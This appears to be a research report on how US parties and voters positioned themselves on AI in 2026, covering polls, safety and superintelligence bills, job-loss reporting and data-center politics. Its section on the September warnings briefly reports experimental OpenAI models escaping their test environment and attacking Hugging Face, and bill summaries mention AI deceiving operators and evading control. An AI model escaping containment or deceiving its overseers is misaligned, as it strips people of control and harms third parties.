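Many Americans say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask about it, but few raise it themselves. In its July survey, Pew asked half of the respondents an open question about which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. Two percent named AI or technology, 27 percent named an economic issue, and another 27 percent had no answer. Yet 49 percent of people in the same survey said they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, more than the 44 percent who were very concerned about people being unable to find work.

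Few voters choose AI as a top issue even when a poll lists it as an option. In May, a poll for Puck (2026) asked voters to pick the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. Two percent chose AI first and another 2 percent chose it second, while 52 percent put the cost of living in their top two.

Direct questions about AI give a very different impression. In Quinnipiac University's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI, and 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent held that view in October. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter rules for AI.

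Both sets of answers can be sincere. Respondents can agree that AI needs rules without weighing it against rent and groceries, whereas an open question makes them choose which concerns to name. The open question probably understates concern about AI, because someone who names jobs or electricity bills may be thinking partly of AI. The Pew and Puck polls also predate the September warnings, which may have moved AI up the list, though it would have to move a long way to rival the cost of living.

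If few Americans rank AI among their top issues, a party's lead in trust on AI will probably decide few votes directly. That lead may still matter to legislators, who can write AI rules without much fear that voters will punish them for the details.

### How the parties changed places

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, the Republican share had fallen nine points to 50 percent and the Democratic share had risen five points to 51 percent, as reported in Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue*.

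In Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey, 49 percent of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. The question was worded differently from Pew's, so the two surveys don't form a single trend. Democrats and Republicans differed mainly in how strongly they were concerned, since 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned.

Democrats and Republicans are closer on the speed of AI development. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) reported that 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. When YouGov worded the question differently in July, the shares were 68 and 56 percent. Most Republicans shared this worry in both polls, even though their president was promoting the industry.

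A daily survey helps date the change. For *Support for AI Development*, the sociologist Jones (2026) has paid 11 Americans a day since April 2024 to rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. It seems to have risen slightly until about April 2025 and then declined.

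Republican support passed Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and it stayed higher. The exact month is uncertain because eleven respondents a day is only about 330 a month, a small sample to divide by party. The respondents also came from an online panel, and only about 5 percent were 65 or older. But support changed at clearly different rates in the two parties over the whole period, and that result doesn't depend on any single month.

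Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies diverged over the same years. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known American companies by reputation, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios reported. The gap also widened for Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and for Meta and X. John Gerzema, who runs the polling company, said that large technology companies had leaned left in its surveys for a decade and that AI companies had now shifted right. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the exception, with a gap of 1 point.

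### Cues, power and older beliefs

The reversal has three likely explanations. Voters may have taken cues from party leaders, with Republicans warming to AI because Trump did. They may instead have responded to which party governs, since people tend to feel safer about a powerful technology when their own party oversees it. Or they may have applied existing beliefs about who gains and loses from economic change.

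A survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and co-authors supports the third explanation. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the four groups of people they found by statistically clustering similar answers. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some systems. Optimists preferred education and retraining. These beliefs matched party preferences, and Borwein and co-authors concluded that politicians could easily exploit them.

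But the survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show whether people chose a party because of their beliefs or took their beliefs from the party. Long-held views about business and labor also change too slowly to explain why the parties swapped places within about three years. Those views could still explain part of the Democratic increase, because people who already distrusted employers had more reason to worry about AI as it came to look like a threat to workers. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026.

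Age is another possible cause, because young adults lean Democratic and are growing more wary of AI (McClain and Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). But age can't explain much of the 21-point gap between the parties in Quinnipiac's March survey, where 35 percent of the youngest generation and 39 percent of baby boomers were very concerned.

The timing fits a change in power well. Republicans were the more worried party under President Biden, a Democrat, but not after Trump's election. In Jones's data, the shift came before Trump took office and about two months before Vice President Vance's speech in Paris about AI opportunity. Jones suggests that support for a powerful new technology may depend on how much power one's party has in the federal government. A Pew survey from March 2025 also fits this explanation. Fifty-four percent of Republicans but only 36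 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. When asked about the European Union, most Democrats trusted it to do so and most Republicans did not.

In Quinnipiac's March survey, 42 percent of independents were very concerned, much closer to the Democratic figure than to the Republican one. In the Fox poll, 64 percent of independents and 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavorable view of AI, while 53 percent of Republicans had a favorable one. Republicans were therefore the unusual group in 2026, which suggests that something reassured them, and not just that Democrats were reacting against Trump.

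Party cues could have provided some of that reassurance. In the Navigator surveys, Republicans' net favorability toward AI (the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one) rose from −1 in September 2026 to +15 in October. Between the two surveys, Trump hosted AI executives at a summit and argued that their companies should regulate themselves, though 59% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about this news. Republicans' net favorability had also been +17 in December 2025, so October looks more like a recovery from a bad month than new enthusiasm.

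Republican voters have not followed Trump very far on rules for AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked whether they cared more about safety or innovation in AI. Seventy-three percent of Republicans chose safety and 18 percent chose innovation, although more of them thought Trump put innovation first than thought he put safety first. Seventy-seven percent approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy. Only 18 percent disapproved of that policy, and the other 42 percent were not sure. It is easy to choose "safety" in a poll, so the gap between Trump's two approval ratings is probably stronger evidence.

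The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same people, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53 to 58 percent between the surveys, but with about 500 Republicans in each, that change could be chance. Republican opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 39 to 54 percent, which is too large a change to dismiss. If Republicans were simply copying a president who wanted to build AI quickly, both numbers should have fallen.

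Voters divide more by party when a question names politicians. In the first Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 73 percent of Democrats said Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done better than Trump at regulating AI, and 68 percent of Republicans said she would have done worse. The same respondents were much less divided over whether the government had done too little, and majorities of both parties said it had. Even with the politicians named, AI divided them a little less than older issues did. Twenty-two percent of each party expected no difference between Harris and Trump on AI, compared with 10 percent on the economy.

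Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A strong cue from that dispute should have led Republicans to rate Anthropic well below Democrats' rating, while being in power, on its own, should have led them to rate it well above, as they did OpenAI. The two effects may have roughly canceled out. But many people may not have followed the dispute, since 83 percent of Americans in Navigator's October survey did not know who Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was.

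The evidence suggests that the parties changed places mainly because of which party held power, and that cues from party leaders affect how Republicans feel about AI more than what they want done about it. It can't settle the question, because Trump's victory changed who governs and gave Republicans a leader who promotes AI at almost the same time. A Democratic president who was wary of AI would separate the two explanations, because Democrats would worry less if they care mainly about who is in charge but stay worried if they follow their leaders.

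### What happens when politicians take AI up

An experiment could test sooner whether voters follow party cues. Researchers would describe the same AI rule to three random groups, telling one that Democrats support it, another that Republicans do, and mentioning no party to the third. Any difference in support between the groups would be the effect of the cue.

An ordinary poll can't separate opinions of a policy from opinions of the party behind it, even if it mentions the party. In December 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. Because no comparison group saw the question without the names, the answers mix opinions of the bill with opinions of Trump. Annenberg's question about Harris has the same problem.

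*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political arguments about AI, which are similar to party cues, in a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. At the start, most participants knew little about AI and automation and were pessimistic about their effects on work, and many wanted the government to step in. The researchers then presented competing political accounts of the economic effects and let participants sign real petitions on Change.org.

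The political accounts shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but they also made people less willing to take part. Support for the most extreme petitions fell, which reduced polarization overall. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had hesitated to make AI a bigger issue. Many people wanted more action than they were getting, but making it a political argument seemed to put them off.

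The experiment concerned jobs and automation, so people might respond differently to warnings about catastrophe. Signing a petition also differs from voting, and one exposure to an argument is much weaker than a year of campaign speeches. Potential 2028 Democratic candidates evidently expected to gain from talking about AI, since they did so increasingly during 2026. But if the result holds outside the experiment, they could persuade voters to want stricter rules and still find fewer of them willing to campaign for a bill.

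## Which party claims the danger of catastrophe?

A bill or a speech usually shows which fear a politician has in mind, while a poll question about "AI" does not. By December 2026, members of both parties had proposed laws against AI systems that escape human control. Democrats spoke of this danger more often, and the most drastic bill came from their side. President Trump called the danger a hoax, although a Republican senator had introduced a detailed bill about it a year earlier.

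### Hawley's testing bill

That senator was Josh Hawley of Missouri, a conservative critic of large technology companies. In September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025). The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, a threshold that exempts all but the largest models. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

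The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of human control and a system's attempts to deceive its operators, but also serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market. The department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. It would also develop options, including nationalization, for dealing with superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most mental work). Hawley's Senate office justified the program in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) by saying that the risks of Big Tech's products were growing "unchecked and underreported".

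The bill is milder than its fines suggest. It bars a release only if the developer refuses to take part or to supply information, so a company could still release a system that did badly in the tests. In September 2026, Hawley described the bill as a way to firm up testing that the administration was already doing informally, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

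Few Republicans joined Hawley. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from AIP's science policy news service FYI, lists one Democratic cosponsor and no Republican cosponsors for his bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was at least sympathetic. Her Senate office published a draft package of technology laws that includes an advanced AI evaluation program, under almost the same headings as Hawley's bill.

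Some of the pressure on Republicans comes from outside Congress. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to Trump that welcomed AI tools for curing disease but opposed autonomous machines smarter than people. That October Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser with a populist following, signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has also challenged the industry, but the "AI bill of rights" he proposed in December 2025 dealt mainly with children, privacy and consumer protection.

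*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts Trump-supporting populists among six groups that shape AI politics. In the 2026 elections they were most visible as voters who opposed data centers. A conservative constituency clearly opposes the AI companies, but much of it does so for reasons other than a fear of extinction.

### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sides with the Democrats, went much further than Hawley. On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

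*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence. A system qualifies as superintelligence if it can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

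The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would separately ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

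Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence very broadly. A system qualifies if it matches people across many tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale do that. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill counts a system as superintelligent only if it can also work autonomously for long periods and might change itself in ways that evade human control.

Sanders argued that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more powerful. He compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a pandemic. In his Senate office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and argue that none had taken meaningful steps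 to keep the promise. Sanders's office also blames "AI oligarchs" in the release, a phrase that connects loss of control to the left's older complaint about concentrated wealth. This framing probably helps the bill among progressives, but makes it harder for a Republican to sign on.

The press release lists no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar. Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill when it was unveiled on September 23, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Progressives in Congress also wanted Democratic presidential candidates to make the bill a top priority, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). But the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants stricter safety rules,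 praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

### Democrats who want tests and disclosure

Other Democrats who work on frontier AI have proposed narrower rules, usually with a Republican partner.

| Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI; federal approval before release |
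| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Mandatory federal testing of the largest models |
| Representatives Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | A "kill switch" in powerful models; federal power to order a shutdown |
| Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Public safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; three-year block on state laws about AI development |
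| Senators Thune (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Text still unreleased in mid-September 2026; based on an earlier bill about AI innovation and accountability |

Obernolte and Trahan's bill requires the least of companies, and some Democrats and safety advocates dislike it because it would preempt state laws. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent testing and opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak. So Democrats who agree that the danger is serious still disagree about whether to ban the most advanced systems, test them, or make companies publish their plans.

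### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, a resignation at Anthropic brought the subject far more attention. The researcher Jacob Coxon had left after four months, giving up shares in the company, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. A few days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him.

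Lawmakers could connect these warnings to a recent incident. OpenAI had disclosed that experimental models had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, asked for a special session on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee. But Moran, the Republican behind the kill-switch bill, stressed that "we need AI to flourish", and a senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think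 he's wrong."

Few, if any, of these responses show a clear change of position. Lieu, Moran, Hawley and Sanders already had proposals, and the warnings mainly gave them a larger audience. However, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate, although it predicted slow progress.

Congress also had little time. The House planned to meet for only four more days before the November elections, and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had scheduled a narrow bill on data centers. Sanders arranged a private briefing on September 16 for senators of both parties with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Coxon agreed to testify in public on October 5, but to the New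 York City Council, which was considering its own AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

State leaders could act faster. In September Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, published a plan to regulate AI. Both might run for president in 2028.

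### Trump and the "hoax"

Trump responded to the warnings with six social media posts on September 14. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and compared the fear of an AI takeover to the Russia investigation and the "Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He argued that AI and data centers were driving growth and that a slowdown would waste the American lead over China.

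Vice President Vance and Speaker Johnson backed the president. Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but a moratorium would give up the country's edge over China. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted regulation to start with the industry.

These posts gave Republicans a much clearer party cue on catastrophic risk than before. Hawley had presented the risk as a new problem of testing and national security. Trump put it next to climate change, on which the parties had long disagreed, and blamed Democrats for raising it. Most Republican voters still chose safety over innovation in a poll that month, but Republican lawmakers probably have more to lose by contradicting Trump in public.

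### Do the warnings serve the AI companies?

Some of Trump's allies argue that the alarm is manufactured. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts also suggested the September warnings were a coordinated campaign connected to the election and to the threat from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, the conservative writer Stauffer (2026) also noted how closely the warnings coincided with a push for regulation.

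The economic argument for this suspicion is that regulation protects large companies because they can afford tests, lawyers and paperwork that would ruin a smaller rival. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky who has often opposed Trump, believes that technology executives write the rules for themselves and fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Some facts are consistent with this suspicion. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic has also paid for campaigns to elect supporters of AI rules.

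But Coxon gave up shares to issue the warning, and the employees who endorsed Sanders's bill were supporting a ban that would stop much of their own employers' work. Trump also undercut the argument that leading companies want regulation as a way to beat competitors. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes his post asking why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Regulation that would bankrupt those companies can't also help them beat competitors.

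How far the suspicion is justified depends on the proposed law. A light disclosure rule that also blocks stricter state laws could suit a large company well. A pause would hurt the leading companies most, and Hawley's threshold would exempt small developers, although the bill treats an open-source release of a very large model like any other release. Amodei's position makes sense whether or not the suspicion is justified. He would accept a verifiable pause that included China, but thinks one unlikely, and meanwhile wants strong regulation at home and tighter limits on China's access to chips. In any case, a company's motives can't show whether its models are dangerous.

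### What party leaders have adopted

In mid-September neither party's leaders had a plan for catastrophic risk. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was unsure whether the bill with Klobuchar would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch on September 15, the day after Trump's posts. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, told lawmakers to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). But he offered Trahan's bill as an example of the party's work and had not decided whether to support a select committee.

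Meanwhile, strategists in three competitive House races were privately telling Democratic candidates to avoid the subject of AI regulation because they feared heavy spending by the industry, according to a Politico report quoted in *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026).

Democrats moved closer to adopting the issue after they won both chambers in November. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, for majority leader. In an open letter to both, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, demanded a plan on AI safety from the first day (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026). He wanted independent evaluation of AI models and protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Hickenlooper wrote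 that a new AI committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which makes competence ownership an explicit goal.

Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He argued for acting quickly because of recent cyber disruptions, and his plan did not include Sanders's ban. Democrats seeking to lead the party were therefore starting to claim AI safety, but in a form closer to Hawley's bill than to Sanders's, with more emphasis on attacks and accountability than on human extinction.

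Democrats also planned many AI bills for January 2027 (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Before the election, Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026), so most of these bills will need Republican votes to become law.

Supporters of AI rules disagree about whether Democrats owning the issue would help. In Gage's account, the people most worried about catastrophe think both parties have to own it, while left-wing populists want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. In one attempt at bipartisan ownership, three House members set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus near the end of 2026. It was the first caucus in Congress to focus on the risks of advanced AI, and Moran was its only Republican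 founder.

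## Which party claims job loss and data centers?

By August 2026, candidates in at least 45 states had mentioned AI on their campaign websites, and data centers were by far their most common AI policy topic, according to a Washington Post analysis that Desjardins and Anderson covered for PBS. Democrats had the stronger claim to the fear of job loss. Neither party owned the data center issue, because politicians in both had spent years inviting data centers in.

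### Where the parties' reputations point

Egan found that Democrats own jobs as an issue, so a warning that large companies will replace workers with software suits them. Opposition to data centers also suits them when residents blame a rich company for their electric bills. But the building trades unions, whose members construct data centers, want the work, and Democrats usually want those unions' support.

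Republicans also have reasons to take either side. Supporting construction fits their reputation for promoting growth, and President Trump argues that communities should welcome data centers for the jobs, investment and strategic value, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. But Republicans represent most of rural America and tend to favor local control, so they also have reason to side with a farming county that doesn't want a data center.

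Job loss and data centers also affect different places. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports a Brookings Institution analysis of counties where many people do work that AI could handle. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, mainly because office work clusters in cities. Data centers have been built mostly in rural states. Democrats who campaign on job loss are therefore often speaking to existing supporters, but they can use anger at data centers to reach people who usually vote Republican.

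### A forecast of 100 million lost jobs

Bernie Sanders made the largest claim about job loss. In October 2025, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a report by his minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff had ChatGPT go through the federal government's job descriptions for the whole economy and predict which tasks machines could perform. By this method, 89 percent of fast food and counter jobs would disappear, along with 64 percent of accounting jobs and 40 percent of registered nursing jobs.

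This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's guess that a machine could do a task doesn't show that employers would find the machine cheaper or that no new jobs would appear. The staff conceded that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis had all of ChatGPT's limitations.

The report does define the problem clearly, though. It begins with wages, saying that the average worker earns nearly $30 a week less than in 1973, after inflation, while productivity has risen 150 percent. It blames corporations for this and accuses Trump of making things worse. Its remedies include a tax on robots, a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, worker-elected seats on company boards, a ban on stock buybacks and a doubling of union membership. Apart from the robot tax, most of these would appeal to the same people even if AI did not exist. This makes job loss an easy issue for progressives to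 adopt, but it leaves Republicans little to vote for.

### Both parties want to count the layoffs

Other senators began by asking for better data on job losses. In November 2025 Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) adds that the reports would also cover new hires.

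Hawley, a populist Republican, warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. He was repeating a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which the staff of Sanders, a democratic socialist, had already quoted.

A House version followed in June 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Its sponsors were two Democrats and one Republican, James Moylan, who represents Guam and can't vote on the final passage of bills.

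The AI Workforce PREPARE Act had broader Republican support. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in December 2025 with Hickenlooper's backing, and one more Democrat and two more Republicans signed on. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Experts at a July hearing on the subject mostly played down the threat of mass unemployment. One of them, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, saw slower hiring of young workers in fields exposed to AI but no broad job losses so far.

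The agreement ended over a bill that would cost money. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and up to 52 weeks of payments when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. All three cosponsors were Democrats, including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). As with the early state laws, Democrats may see a reporting rule as a first step toward larger benefits, while Republicans may see it as a cheaper alternative.

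Three states with Democratic governors have acted to make employers disclose layoffs related to AI. New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026, and California's will follow in July 2027. In New York's first year, no employer reported that AI had caused a layoff. Nationally, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts in which employers cited AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Some companies may be publicly blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or may be unwilling to admit on an official form that AI caused a layoff. Giella's figures suggest that a reporting law with loose definitions won't establish how many jobs AI has eliminated.

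### A moratorium with conditions

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, tried to address jobs, electricity costs and catastrophic risk in one bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed certain other laws. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, let communities reject new projects, and keep data centers from raising household electric bills.

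The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. The export ban partly answers the objection that a moratorium would just send the industry abroad, but it could not stop a country from making its own chips.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, March 2026) described the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". A voter who supported the bill because of electricity costs would also be supporting federal safety review of new models.

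The House announcement in June put slightly less weight on catastrophe. Sanders's summary had said that harmful products threaten "the future of humanity", but *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) instead referred to "long-term economic and social stability". Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm", so the change may mean little. All nine cosponsors were Democrats, and *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Associated Press) described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

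### What possible presidential candidates talked about

Democrats with national ambitions took up technology quickly in 2026, though some of their statements were about phones in schools rather than AI. In an analysis commissioned by Reset Tech, Upswing examined nearly 30,000 X posts from 38 accounts linked to 21 Democrats seen as possible 2028 candidates, and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who held office. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, where it became the second most common topic.

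Reset Tech's US director told Mills and Curi that Democrats were "taking a meaningful advantage" on an issue that either party could have claimed. The counts alone don't establish such an advantage, because politicians post more as an election approaches and Upswing studied no Republicans for comparison.

In the Washington Post's analysis, Democrats were much more likely to discuss AI on their campaign websites and were more negative about it, while Republicans concentrated on national security and beating China. But Clara Ence Morse, one of the Post reporters, told Desjardins and Anderson that neither party had developed a settled position on AI, and that a candidate's ideology did not predict their views on it as it would on abortion or immigration.

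### Governors change their minds

Public opinion turned against data centers within a year. In September 2025, a Heatmap poll found that 44 percent of people favored building them and 42 percent opposed it. In 2026, 64 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and only 14 percent were willing to live near one, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). This shift left the governors who had courted the industry politically vulnerable.

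Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called the state "the epicenter of AI development". Gina Hinojosa, his Democratic opponent, called it the "wild west of data centers". On August 3 Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the state's main power grid and told regulators to let none proceed until the audit was finished. Requests to connect had reached about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). FOX 7 Austin's *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers* reported that Hinojosa wanted an emergency order imposing a moratorium until the legislature could meet.

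Within two weeks, at least 43 companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, had endorsed Abbott's audit, according to *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support* (Cobler, 2026). Nobody had said how long the audit would last or what regulators would do with the results. Jim Henson, director of the Texas Politics Project, called the effort "performative". The companies' support suggests that they did not expect the audit to burden them much, though they may have feared something worse.

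In Pennsylvania the parties had the opposite roles. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, had also spent years attracting data centers, and his Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. On August 18 Shapiro signed an order that requires developers to pay their own energy costs, meet environmental standards and get local approval (6abc Philadelphia, *Pa. Governor Shapiro sets new requirements for data center projects*, 2026). In a speech, he called companies that recklessly push projects "greedy" and "predatory" (The Express, *Gov. Shapiro signs data center executive order. Critics say it falls short*, 2026). The order effectively halts new projects that local officials oppose, though it is not a moratorium (Aton and Marshall, *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers*, 2026).

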